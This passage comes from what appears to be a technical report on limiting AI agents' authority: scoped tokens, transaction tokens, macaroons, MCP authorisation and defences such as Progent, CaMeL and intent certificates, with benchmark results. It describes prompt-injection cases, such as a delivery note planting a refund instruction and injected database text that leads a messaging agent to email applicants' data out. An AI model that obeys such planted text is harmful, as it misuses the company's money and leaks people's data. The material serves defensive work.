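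For the administrative interface, the damage stays at 5, but the effort rises from 2 back to 4 because the contractor's password now works only with an approved device and a second login factor. An attacker who takes over both the contractor's account and device can still do whatever the contractor may do. Rose and colleagues give a similar example, in which an attacker with a human resources employee's credentials and computer may still be able to open the employee database.

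The decision point also adds a privileged interface, which staff use to change the rules and which accounts for a quarter of the new total. If the company protected this interface as badly as the contractor protected the old password, its effort would be 2, its contribution 2.5 and the total 6.25, which would cancel most of the improvement.

The email package still contributes 1.0, because the gateway will evaluate a hijacked version's requests as the agent's own. The hijacked package can also use any credential the agent holds for a service with no enforcement point in front of it, where only the limits built into the credential apply.

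## Credentials limited to one task

The limits built into a credential depend on what information it can carry. The decision on order 1182 was based on three facts: who was acting (the refunds agent), for whom (customer 507) and for what (a refund of at most £40). Many credentials carry only one of these facts, and some carry none.

### Who the log names

If an agent issues a wrong refund, what staff can learn from the payments service's log depends on the credential the agent used.

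| Credential | Log entry |
|---|---|
| API key shared by all three agents | Key `support-1` refunded £40 on order 1182 |
| Login session borrowed from Priya, a staff member | Priya refunded £40 on order 1182 |
| The agent's own identity | The refunds agent refunded £40 on order 1182 |

As with a shared service account, staff can't tell from the shared key which agent made a payment, or whether someone who had copied the key made it. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post on agent identity, adds that API keys give broad access to a service and that people often leave them unprotected in configuration files and logs.

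The borrowed session is worse in one respect, because the log wrongly attributes the agent's actions to Priya. She may have been asleep at the time, but neither she nor the company can prove it from the log. The agent can also do everything else Priya can. People lend agents their logins anyway because it requires no setup.

The company could give the agent its own identity with SPIFFE, a framework for issuing cryptographic identities to running programs. A service on the host checks attributes of the program, such as its user account and container, and issues it a short-lived certificate, so the agent needs no stored password to obtain its first credential. The certificate identifies only the agent, so the customer and the task in the log entry have to come from the token that the agent presents with its request.

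### From a scope to a named operation

OAuth limits a token with scopes, which are short labels such as `refunds:write`. A scope usually covers a whole kind of operation, so an agent with the `refunds:write` scope can refund every order. A company could invent a label for each order, but OAuth has no agreed way to write an order number or an amount into a label.

Rich authorisation requests fill this gap. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards as numbered documents called RFCs, defined them in RFC 9396 in 2023. The program that wants a token describes the exact operation:

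```
{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["issue"],
  "identifier": "order-1182",
  "maxPence": 4000
}
```

The standard requires only the `type` field and suggests names for a few other common ones. The payments service defines the rest, in this example `maxPence`, and has to enforce them. The company's website, not the agent, should write this description from the customer's form, as with the recorded task.

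Token exchange (RFC 8693, from 2020) adds the customer and the agent to the token. The agent sends two tokens, one for the customer and one for itself, to the authorisation server, which issues a third. In the new token, the `sub` field names the customer and the `act` field names the agent. The log entry can now read "the refunds agent, for customer 507, refunded £40 on order 1182". The standard also permits impersonation, in which the new token names only the customer. That would recreate the problem with Priya's session, so the owner should configure the server to require `act`.

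When one agent passes work to another, the `act` fields nest and record the whole chain. Under RFC 8693, services must base their decisions on the current actor only and treat the earlier ones as information. This fits poorly with the advice of Surapani and colleagues to consider every principal in the chain. A payments service that follows the RFC strictly couldn't refuse a request on the grounds that an agent two steps back was under suspicion.

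These tokens are normally bearer tokens, which a service accepts from anyone who presents them. RFC 9449 (2023) describes Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), a way to bind a token to its holder.

1. The agent creates a private key, which it keeps, and a matching public key.
2. The authorisation server puts a fingerprint of the public key into the token.
3. With each request, the agent sends a short statement signed with the private key. The statement includes the time, the address of the service and the type of request.
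4. The service checks the signature against the fingerprint in the token.

A thief who copies the token from a log can't sign the statement, so the copy is useless. DPoP would have hindered the use of Drift's stolen tokens only if the attacker hadn't also stolen the private keys, which Drift would have had to store somewhere. Special hardware can sign without revealing the key, but an attacker who controls the agent's process can still use the hardware to sign requests. The signature also doesn't cover the request body, so it wouldn't protect a refund amount from being changed in transit.

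### The token for one refund

A refund request may pass through several services inside the company, and each one needs information about the task. *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026) proposes a token to carry this information.

1. The customer submits the refund form, and the website receives it along with the token from the customer's login.
2. The website sends that token to a transaction token service, with the purpose and details of the refund.
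3. The service checks that the website may request such a token, and that the purpose is no broader than the customer's login allows. It then signs a transaction token and returns it.
4. The website gives the transaction token to the refunds agent, which attaches it to the refund request. Each service on the route checks the signature, the expiry time and whether the token belongs to the company's systems.

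The basic design has no field for the agent. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, 2026) adds one, called `act`. With this field, the token for the £40 refund would contain the following.

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iat` | 10:00 | Time of issue |
| `exp` | 10:05 | Time of expiry |
| `aud` | `support.example` | The company's own systems, the only place where the token is valid |
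| `txn` | `7f3a91` | Unique identifier of this transaction |
| `sub` | `customer-507` | The person for whom the agent acts |
| `act` | `refunds-agent` | The agent that acts |
| `req_wl` | `website` | The program that requested the token |
| `scope` | `refund.issue` | The purpose |
| `tctx` | Order 1182, at most 4,000 pence | Details that stay fixed along the whole route |
| `rctx` | Customer logged in with a password | Circumstances of the original request |

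The agent can't change 1182 to 1183, because any change would invalidate the signature. The gateway in front of the payments service still needs its rule, since the token contains the limits but, under the draft, each service determines what those limits permit.

A transaction token doesn't prove who is presenting it, so the agent also has to authenticate with its own certificate. The token also doesn't resist replay, as Tulshibagwale and colleagues acknowledge. Anyone who copies it and can reach the gateway as an accepted caller can use it until it expires. The gateway can refuse any `txn` value it has seen before, but this is difficult if the company runs several copies of the gateway that don't share their records. The draft also forbids services from logging complete tokens, but they can log a hash, or the contents without the signature.

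Short expiry times cause problems when a task has to wait for a person. If staff take 20 minutes to approve a refund, the token will have expired, and the draft doesn't allow the token service to replace an expired token. The company would have to request a new one based on the task that the website recorded.

Transaction tokens aren't yet a standard. Version 11 of Tulshibagwale and colleagues' draft appeared on 30 July 2026. In early September, the IETF's status page listed the draft as having the working group's consensus and waiting for a write-up. The working group planned to submit it in December to the steering group that approves IETF standards. Raut's extension is an individual proposal at a much earlier stage, and was due to expire on 23 November unless Raut renewed it.

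### Attenuation

An agent that hands part of its work to another agent should hand over only the authority for that part. Attenuation is the rule that each delegation can narrow authority but never widen it. If *A₀* is the set of actions open to the user, *A₁* the set open to the agent and *A₂* the set open to a sub-agent, then

$$A_2 \subseteq A_1 \subseteq A_0$$

Suppose the refunds agent uses a sub-agent to find out whether the courier lost the kettle.

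| Holder | May do | Until |
|---|---|---|
| Customer 507 | See own orders and deliveries, request refunds on them | End of the login session |
| Refunds agent | See order 1182 and its delivery record, request a refund of up to £40 on it | One hour after the form |
| Sub-agent | See the delivery record for order 1182 | Five minutes after it starts |

The sub-agent reads the courier's delivery note, which may contain a planted instruction. If the note tells it to refund order 1183 and it obeys, the request fails because its credentials don't permit any refunds. It could still falsely report that the kettle never arrived, and the refunds agent might then pay the £40.

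With transaction tokens, an agent asks the token service for a narrower replacement. The service must not expand the permitted actions or change the user, and it must preserve the record of which programs requested the earlier tokens. But it may give the replacement a later expiry than the original. Strictly speaking, this breaks the rule, because authority that should have ended at 10:05 can continue. Tulshibagwale and colleagues recommend limiting the number of replacements, and the support company could forbid extensions.

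Each replacement requires a call to the token service, but macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues introduced in 2014, let the holder add restrictions without asking the issuer. They use an HMAC, a function that combines a secret with a text to produce a short code. Nobody can produce the right code without the secret, or work backwards from the code to the secret.

The issuer has a secret key *K*. It writes an identifier, *id*, and a first restriction, *c₁*, "order 1182, at most £40". The refunds agent adds a second restriction, *c₂*, "delivery record only", before passing the macaroon on. The codes are

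$$t_0 = \mathrm{HMAC}(K, id), \qquad t_1 = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_0, c_1), \qquad t_2 = \mathrm{HMAC}(t_1, c_2)$$

The refunds agent receives *id*, *c₁* and *t₁*. It computes *t₂* using *t₁* as the secret, then gives the sub-agent *id*, both restrictions and *t₂*, but keeps *t₁*. A service that has *K* can recompute the chain, compare the result with *t₂* and check that the request meets both restrictions. To remove *c₂*, the sub-agent would need *t₁*, which it can't compute from *t₂*. The sub-agent can add a third restriction in the same way.

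The main drawback is that every service that checks macaroons needs *K* or has to ask a service that has it, and anyone with *K* can create new macaroons. Biscuit, a later design, uses public-key signatures, so a service can check a token without being able to issue one. The issuer of either kind has no record of who passed a token to whom unless the holders report it.

Neither macaroons nor replacement tokens force an agent to narrow the authority it passes on. A careless or hijacked refunds agent can give the sub-agent its full authority, but that authority only covers a £40 refund on one order.

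### How long a stolen token works

A 90-day token lasts 25,920 times as long as a five-minute one. If a thief steals a token at a random point in its life, the average time left is 45 days for the 90-day token and two and a half minutes for the five-minute one. Short lifetimes help most when a thief finds a token long after it was issued, for instance in an old log or backup.

Short-lived tokens help much less against a fast attacker. A program that reads 100 customer records a second can copy 30,000 of them in five minutes, so a short-lived token for the entire database is still dangerous. A token for one customer's record exposes only that record, however long it lasts. An owner should therefore limit both how long a token lasts and what it can access.

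A thief who copies a 90-day refresh token can keep requesting new access tokens until the refresh token expires, even if each access token lasts only five minutes. For this reason, the transaction token draft forbids the token service from issuing refresh tokens. Where an application needs them, the authorisation server can replace the refresh token each time the application uses it, which is called rotation. If the thief and the application then both try to use the same refresh token, the server can detect the theft and cancel the grant.

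Short lifetimes reduce reliability. An agent that works continuously for 90 days needs 25,920 five-minute tokens instead of one 90-day token, so the company has to automate issuing them and keep the token service running. The company may reasonably accept a longer lifetime for a token that only allows an agent to read public delivery times.

### The MCP authorisation specification

MCP's current specification, dated 28 July 2026, uses OAuth for connections to remote tool servers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), authorisation is optional, which may help explain why Zhou and colleagues found so many servers without it. A server on the agent's machine that communicates through standard input and output should instead get its credentials from its environment. The LiteLLM malware searched environment variables, among other places.

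If a remote server uses authorisation, the agent's software must name that server when it asks for a token and send the token with every request. The server must reject tokens issued for another server. If the company's email tool server turned malicious and tried to use the token it received at the payments tool server, the payments server would refuse it because it names the email server. The standards that the specification builds on include bearer tokens but not DPoP, so a thief could still use a stolen token at the email server itself.

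A tool server often needs to call another service, and the easiest way is to forward the token it received. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids forwarding the token. A payments tool server, for example, must obtain a separate token from the payments service's authorisation server. If tool servers could forward tokens, the payments service would have to accept tokens issued for other services, so a thief could use a token stolen from any tool server. The payments service's log might also show the agent as the caller and omit the tool server.

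The ban doesn't specify how the second token should identify the customer. In May, tianpan.co's *OAuth in MCP* (2026) criticised the specification for leaving this to each developer and said companies were improvising. It also noted an open request to add token exchange, which would put both parties in the new token. The July security requirements repeat the ban without prescribing a method. A developer could comply by giving the tool server one powerful account at the payments service, but the service would again be unable to tell customers' requests apart.

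The way MCP adds permissions also works against task-limited access. When a request needs a scope that the current token lacks, the server refuses it and lists the missing scope. The agent's software should then request a new token with that scope and all the scopes it requested before, so that the agent keeps permissions it may need again. If an agent looks up an order, pays a refund and corrects an address in the same session, its token ends up covering all three kinds of work. A planted instruction that arrives late can therefore do more harm than one that arrives early. The company can avoid this by starting each task with a new, narrow token.

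### NIST's project on agent identity

The US standards institute is working on guidance for organisations that have to combine these mechanisms. In February 2026, Booth, Fisher and colleagues outlined a possible project in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* and asked for advice. Their questions included whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last for one task, how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do, and how to limit the damage after a successful prompt injection.

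The paper proposed building on existing standards, including MCP, OAuth and SPIFFE. It covered organisations' own agents and left out external agents from untrusted sources. NIST planned to build examples in its laboratory with commercial products, then publish a practice guide.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. NIST has released a summary of them and now accepts further comments on a rolling basis, as described in NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (NCCoE is NIST's cybersecurity centre, and "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that a September 2026 executive order requires federal agencies to use for AI.)

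On 27 October, NIST published ten design tenets based partly on the responses, which Biometric Update summarises in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity that staff can trace to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, with people involved when the stakes are high. The system should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log that the agent can't alter.

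The tenets will guide demonstrations in both company and consumer settings, a wider scope than the February paper proposed. They are design requirements, and NIST accepts that current standards and technology don't yet meet all of them. The demonstrations will be more useful to the support company if they measure how much delay and administration each mechanism adds.

### Extend the old standards or write new ones

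NIST favours extending existing standards. In its August post, it argued that shared credentials, permanent keys and excessive permissions are old problems that agents make worse, and that organisations can already issue short-lived, narrow tokens for a specific service. The refund token supports this view because it uses an established format, and Raut's addition for agents requires no new type of token. Another advantage of existing standards is that many services already support them and researchers have spent years looking for weaknesses in them.

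The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) criticises traditional identity systems for assuming long-lived human accounts, when an agent may exist briefly, update itself and act for many users at once. The coalition, an industry group, proposes tying each agent's identity to verifiable facts, such as a signature of its current code and model, and checking them at every critical operation. Aegis Labs (2026) goes further in its response to NIST, calling agents a third class of actor, distinct from people and service accounts, that needs its own authorisation model.

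The coalition's proposal would catch a hijacked package or a substituted model if the signature covered them. It wouldn't catch a prompt injection, which changes neither the code nor the model. The proposal also looks achievable as an extension to SPIFFE, whose software already inspects a program before issuing an identity. Aegis Labs is right that agents behave differently from service accounts, but this alone doesn't show that agents' tokens need a different format.

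Other proposals would change how services establish trust. In *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), SpruceID, a company that builds digital identity software, wants authorisation policies to be signed documents that different systems can verify independently, instead of permissions that each service keeps in its own form. Such documents could suit chains of agents that cross several organisations, although SpruceID has a commercial interest in their adoption.

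For agents inside one organisation, the case for extending what exists seems stronger. The support company controls the website, the token service and the gateway, so it can make them all use the same fields. Something new is easier to justify when agents cross organisations. Suppose a customer's own shopping agent asks for the refund. The company didn't issue that agent's identity, and if the customer has lent it a password, the company may not be able to tell the agent from the customer. Transaction tokens don't solve this because they are valid only within one organisation's systems, and the draft refers developers to a separate proposal for crossing that boundary. Companies would also have to agree, commercially and legally as well as technically, on who vouches for an agent and who pays when it does something wrong.

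Whichever standards a company uses, it has to decide what goes into each token. A web form supplies the order number and the maximum refund. Customers who write to an agent in ordinary sentences often supply neither, so the company has to work out the permissions from their requests.

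## Deriving permissions from the task, and what tests show

Customers' requests vary too much for an administrator to write all the rules by hand. One customer wants a refund for a leaking kettle, another wants a parcel left with a neighbour, and a third asks which toaster would suit a small kitchen. Each request needs different tools with different limits. Rules broad enough for all three would grant permissions that a single request doesn't need and an attacker could use, while rules tight enough for the toaster question would block the refund.

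Owners often settle for broad permissions. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with a traditional access token. The assistant needs two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository, but the token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository the user can access. A narrower token would suffice for the summary, but the user might next ask the assistant to fix a failing build, which requires write access. Recent systems therefore compute permissions separately for each request.

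### Misleading the component that sets the permissions

A component that derives permissions from ordinary sentences usually contains a language model, so an attacker may be able to mislead it in the same way as the agent. The owner can prevent this by showing the component only the user's request, but the request doesn't always contain enough information. *Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The permissions the agent needs depend on what the email says. If the component is allowed to read emails to find out, an attacker could try to mislead it by sending one.

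Shi and colleagues assume that the user is honest, but the support company's users are outsiders, and a customer can ask for a refund on somebody else's order. Permissions derived from a customer's request, like those derived from any stated task, should therefore only narrow what the company's fixed rules already allow.

### Progent: rules over tool arguments

Progent checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Each rule allows or forbids a tool depending on the call's arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. People can write the rules, or a language model can write them for each task. Suppose customer 507 writes that the kettle from order 1182 arrived cracked and asks for a refund.

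1. Before the agent starts, a model reads the message and the list of tools, and writes rules that let the agent look up order 1182 and refund it.
2. The agent looks up the order. A model that sees this call, but not its result, decides whether the result could justify a change to the rules.
3. If so, the model reads the result and proposes new rules. The kettle cost £40, so it proposes a £40 limit on the refund.
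4. An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the new rules with the old ones. Progent applies the change automatically if it only removes permissions.
5. The agent reads a delivery note with a planted instruction to refund order 1183. If this fools the model into proposing a rule for order 1183, the solver detects the added permission, and the change needs approval.

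Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that the rules *P* allow. New rules *P′* take effect without approval only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

The solver looks for a call that the new rules would allow and the old ones would block. If it finds even one, the change counts as an expansion, even if the new rules remove many other permissions. Unlike the model's judgement, this check gives the same answer every time and doesn't depend on how persuasive the delivery note is.

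However, the solver can't detect a mistake in the first set of rules. If the model had started by allowing refunds on any order, the agent could have refunded order 1183 without any change to the rules. The owner therefore has to trust both the model that writes the first rules and whoever approves expansions.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, only 6 per cent of changes were expansions, and they consider the burden of approval small, but it may not be small on a busy host. If the support company's agents handle 2,000 tasks a week with five rule changes each, staff would have 600 expansions a week to review. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission prompts. Many of those prompts were probably harmless, but at that rate users are unlikely to have read each one carefully.

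Progent also doesn't cover attacks that need only the permissions the task requires, such as text that persuades an agent to recommend one legitimate product over another. It doesn't check what the agent tells the user either. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that hostile tool results may cause the update mechanism to loosen the rules. The solver prevents this only if the owner doesn't approve expansions automatically.

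### CaMeL: a plan fixed before the agent reads outside text

CaMeL, also from 2025, keeps untrusted text from the model that decides what to do. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain that it uses two language models. The planning model sees only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions, and writes the whole task as a short program. The quarantined model reads outside text but has no access to privileged tools. As the program runs, CaMeL records where each piece of data came from.

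If a customer asks for a refund on order 1182 in case the courier has lost it, the program might look like this:

```
note = read_delivery_note("1182")
lost = quarantined_model("Did the courier lose this parcel?", note)
if lost == "yes":
    issue_refund("1182")
```

A planted instruction in the note can't cause a refund on order 1183, because no line of the program issues one. But it could make the quarantined model answer "yes" even if the kettle had arrived, and the customer would get £40 by mistake.

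To limit what an attacker can do through such answers, CaMeL can also apply security policies to each tool call. For example, a policy might block an email that contains private data if the recipient has no right to read it. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) reports that CaMeL's code lost track of some untrusted data in normal mode. Strict mode, which also tracks influence through branches like the `if` above, blocked every attack tested in the paper.

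The owner has to trust the user's request, the planning model's program, the code that runs it and the policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises writing these programs in a restricted form of Python, because features such as dynamic typing make it hard to prove how data will flow. The paper suggests a simpler language designed for security.

Some requests undermine the separation between instructions and data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a rerun of CaMeL with its policy checks turned off, in which the user told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a loop that could call whichever tool the file named, so an attacker who controlled the file controlled the agent. The plan was reasonable, since the user had asked the agent to obey the file. CaMeL's threat model excludes such cases.

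### When CaMeL agents pass work to each other

Peters-Gill and colleagues also show that CaMeL's protection can fail between agents, even when every agent uses it. They built a system of three GPT-5.2 agents, in which one coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. They planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

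1. The user asked the coordinator to send Julie a summary of the applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service.
2. The database agent returned the records along with the planted instruction. Neither its planning model nor the coordinator's saw them, so both agents followed their original plans.
3. The coordinator put the summary, which now contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent.
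4. The messaging agent treated the whole request as coming from its user. Its planning model read the planted instruction and added an email to the outside address.

The agents ran without any policies on data, but a policy might not have helped, because the coordinator passed the text on without the record of where it came from. On the support host, the orders agent could cause the same failure by pasting a courier's note into a request to the refunds agent.

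The researchers' extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. The receiving agent's planning model receives only the trusted instruction, such as "send this summary to Julie", and can't read the summary itself, which arrives as data. This is the same idea as having the refunds agent accept only fixed fields from the orders agent, but it also allows free text.

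### Intent certificates: narrowing existing permissions

*Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) starts from the permissions an agent already has. Its system adds an intent certificate, a short-lived record of what one request justifies. Despite the name, the certificate doesn't prove anyone's identity. On the support host, the system would work as follows.

1. The gateway takes the logged-in customer's message and ignores attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's memory.
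2. A set of rules or a language model turns the message into a certificate. It names the kind of action, the order and the maximum amount, with a level of confidence and an expiry time. The gateway ties it to this customer and session.
3. The gateway hides tools that the certificate doesn't justify, so the agent's model never sees them.
4. When the agent proposes a call, the gateway checks the tool and its arguments against both the certificate and the company's existing permissions.
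5. The gateway then refuses the call, asks the customer to clarify, saves a draft for review, requires confirmation or carries out the action. Risky actions and uncertain certificates never lead to immediate execution.

If *P* is the set of calls that the company's permissions allow and *C* the set that the certificate allows, the agent can at most make the calls in

$$P \cap C$$

Even a completely wrong certificate can't allow a call that the company's permissions exclude. But a certificate that omits the order number or the amount doesn't narrow those permissions. The agent is guaranteed to stay within the customer's request only if the certificate is accurate and the description of what each tool does is correct.

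Zhu and Wang tested three open-weight models on turning 55 requests into certificates. The models identified the kind of action correctly in 73 to 85 per cent of cases, but the exact resources in only 18 to 58 per cent. A certificate that correctly permits a refund but omits the limit would let the agent pay £4,000 instead of £40, unless a fixed rule stopped it.

In a separate test of 54 attack tasks, hiding tools reduced the share of tasks in which a model proposed something unsafe from 50 to 44 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B, and from 93 to 70 per cent for Qwen3-Next-80B. The check on each proposed call then stopped all the remaining unsafe proposals.

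### The AgentDojo benchmark

Many of these systems' developers test them on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) or a variation on it. The benchmark simulates an office suite, Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The original version has 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or booking a hotel, and 27 attacker goals, such as sending money to the attacker's account. It pairs each task with each goal in the same setting, which makes 629 cases in total. The office suite, for example, has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which make 240 of those cases.

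In each case, the program plants an instruction in something the agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Ordinary code then checks whether the agent completed the user's task and whether the attacker's goal was achieved. The researchers avoided using a language model as the judge because a planted instruction might mislead it too. They report three measures.

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks completed when nobody attacks.
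- *Utility under attack* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- *Attack success rate* is the share of attacked cases in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

The 2024 results are now out of date. Models then completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks against the best agents succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. Adding a separate detector for planted instructions reduced the attack success rate to 8 per cent. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they attempted it.

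Debenedetti and colleagues warned against testing defences only with a fixed set of attacks. It is easy to build a defence that stops known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and try a different attack.

### Measured results

The table shows the main tests of each design, run by the researchers who proposed or extended it. The tests use different tasks, models and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank the designs.

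| Design and test | Models and year | Attack success without it | Attack success with it | User tasks completed | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progent on AgentDojo | GPT-4o, 2025 | 39.9% | 1.0% | About the same as without it | 6% of rule changes would need approval |
| CaMeL on MultiAgentDojo, a version for several agents | Five models, 2026 | 12.9% | 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, 0.0% with multi-CaMeL | Fewer with multi-CaMeL, though the strongest models lose little | A second model reads outside text |
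| Intent certificates on the researchers' own tasks | Three open-weight models, 2026 | Not tested | 20.2% saved as drafts, 0% carried out | 0% outright, 33% as drafts | 95% of runs finished within about 10 seconds on two models and 50 on the third |

Progent's 1.0 per cent attack success rate comes from a test in which the researchers approved every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver therefore blocked nothing, and the reduction came from the rules that GPT-4o wrote. The first set of rules alone reduced attack success to 2.5 per cent. Attack success fell to 0 per cent with a person reviewing the rules, but the researchers assumed that the reviewer would always reject a malicious address.

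Progent was also tested against three attacks adapted to it. Two planted text that told the rule-writing model to permit more tools, and the third used an automated search for effective instructions. Attack success rose only slightly, which is encouraging because every expansion of permissions was still approved automatically. Progent also reduced attack success from 6.8 to 0.5 per cent on Claude Sonnet 4, which already resisted most attacks. On ASB, another benchmark, Progent cut attack success from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, and most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions resembled those of tools the task needed.

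The job-applicant demonstration was an attack designed for CaMeL's weak point, so the 0.2 per cent for CaMeL on each agent is weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how the agents pass work to each other. Zhu and Wang tested intent certificates with fixed attacks they had written themselves. None of those attacks was completed, but this is only limited support for certificates, because their gateway already saved risky actions as drafts before they added certificates, and it also carried out no unsafe actions in a test of 176 tasks without them.

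The gateway accepted 40 unsafe drafts in 198 attacked or ambiguous trials, although the certificates should have prevented them. In 24 of the 40, the agent asked for a larger amount than the user had requested, and the certificate's limits were missing or too weak to stop it. Zhu and Wang calculated that processing the limits more strictly would have blocked all 40 but also cut the useful drafts from 36 to 15. They wrote the stricter rules after seeing the failures, so the rules still need testing on new tasks.

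None of the 108 benign trials ended with the task completed. The gateway saved 36 as drafts, and in 67 the model produced a malformed tool call, so much of the failure came from the models rather than from gateway refusals. In the 176-task test, which used prepared certificates instead of a model, the checks raised the median request time only from 0.17 to 0.25 milliseconds.

### Tests on the same cases

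*SecureClaw* (2026) allows a fairer comparison, because it ran Progent and CaMeL on the same 629 attacked cases and 97 benign tasks.

| | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | At least 20 of 629 | 0 of 629 |
| User tasks completed under attack | 337 of 629 | 195 of 629 |
| User tasks completed without an attack | 59 of 97 | 29 of 97 |

CaMeL blocked more attacks but completed only half as many benign tasks. The lower completion rate fits its design, since a program written in advance can't easily adapt to what the agent finds. But *SecureClaw*, which presents a competing defence, had to modify both systems to run the test, so its results may understate how well either performs.

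Zero successes in 629 cases is also compatible with some risk. If the cases were independent, a true success rate of *p* would produce no successes with probability (1 − *p*)⁶²⁹, which is 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.5 per cent. So even a rate of one in 200 would be hard to rule out. The cases aren't independent, though, because they reuse the same 97 tasks.

*AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks instead of reusing a fixed set. It tested CaMeL and DRIFT, a related system in which a model writes the rules. Across nine combinations of defence and model, the generated attacks succeeded in at most 4.4 per cent of cases. Without an attack, the agents completed 26 to 67 per cent of tasks, so the choice of model and defence affected usefulness far more than security.

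How the owner configures a defence can matter as much as which one they choose. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes reruns with CaMeL on the model MiMo-v2.5. With CaMeL's policy checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed far fewer tasks.

Even AgentDojo results may cover different cases. *AgentCap* (2026) uses a later version with 949 attacked cases, and had to restore two attacker goals that Progent's released code leaves out. Shi and colleagues excluded these goals because they only steer the agent towards another legitimate hotel, which Progent isn't meant to prevent. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses 609 cases in one test and inserts the attacker's tool calls directly, as if the attacker fully controlled the model. That test measures how well the enforcement works without any help from the model's own resistance to attacks,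 so its baseline isn't comparable with Progent's 39.9 per cent.

### Agents that choose more authority than they need

These defences block calls outside the task, but an agent may choose an unnecessarily powerful tool for work within it. For example, the accounts agent might open a customer's record with a tool that can also edit it, when a read-only tool would do. Parkinson and colleagues cite a study of 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose such tools more than 30 per cent of the time.

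Their October 2026 proposal, elastic least privilege, would give the agent a budget for borrowing permissions and show it how much each one uses. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow others for a limited time, within a range the owner has set. More powerful permissions use more of the budget, with suggested weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The budget refills gradually, and the agent can save it by choosing a weaker tool or returning a permission early.

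The cost also rises as the agent approaches a combination of properties that the owner has forbidden. If φ is the share of the forbidden combination that the agent already has, the cost is multiplied by

$$s = \frac{1}{1-\varphi}$$

One such combination is exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something. The multiplier is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three and 3 for an agent with two. The system refuses to grant an agent all three. An agent that has read a stranger's email counts as exposed to untrusted text until its session ends, even if it gives up access to the mailbox, because the text is still in its context.

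A model has no inherent reason to save its budget, and a hijacked one might use it all at once, so the component that issues credentials must enforce the limits. The costs are administrative choices, not estimates of likely loss. The 544 scenarios show only that the problem exists. Parkinson and colleagues haven't measured whether agents would respond to the costs, which they list as an open question.

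### Permissions tied to test evidence

Well-chosen permissions can become unsuitable when circumstances change. Suppose the support company tested its refunds agent thoroughly and then let it pay up to £100 without approval, but the supplier later replaced the model. The company's rules and the agent's credentials and tasks would be the same, but the test results would no longer describe the agent in use.

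*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes linking each permission to the evidence that justifies it. The system records the conditions under which a test result applies. When a condition changes, the system re-evaluates the permissions that relied on that result, and may reduce a limit or require human approval. New evidence can restore the permissions, but never beyond a maximum the owner set.

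The system numbers each version of an agent's authority. In Shajari's example, a trading agent gets permission for an order under version 41, and the order waits in a queue. New evidence then reduces the agent's trading limit, which creates version 42. When the order reaches the broker's gateway, the gateway rejects it because its permission belongs to version 41. A check for revoked permissions would miss this outdated permission, since nobody changed a rule or withdrew a credential.

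Shajari tested the November 2026 proposal in one simulated trading system, using prepared scenarios that included rejecting outdated orders. The tests show that the code follows its rules in those scenarios, but they don't measure how often such a system would prevent harm or restrict an agent unnecessarily. The owner also has to identify in advance which changes make a test result invalid, and this seems the hardest part.

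### A refund request with two possible meanings

Suppose customer 507 writes, "The kettle I bought last month leaks. Please refund it, and the postage." The customer bought two kettles last month, order 1182 for £40 and order 1190 for £55, and paid £4 postage on each.

The request doesn't specify which order, and the three designs would probably handle this differently. With Progent, the model might write rules that allow a refund on either order, and the Progent paper accepts that vague requests can lead to excessive permissions. CaMeL's planning model would have to choose an order in its program or include a step that asks. With an intent certificate, low confidence should make the gateway ask the customer which kettle leaks.

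Asking the customer is usually best here, because the answer comes through the same authenticated channel as the request. The company can avoid many such questions by first checking its own order records. If the records showed that the customer had bought only one kettle, the company would not need to ask.

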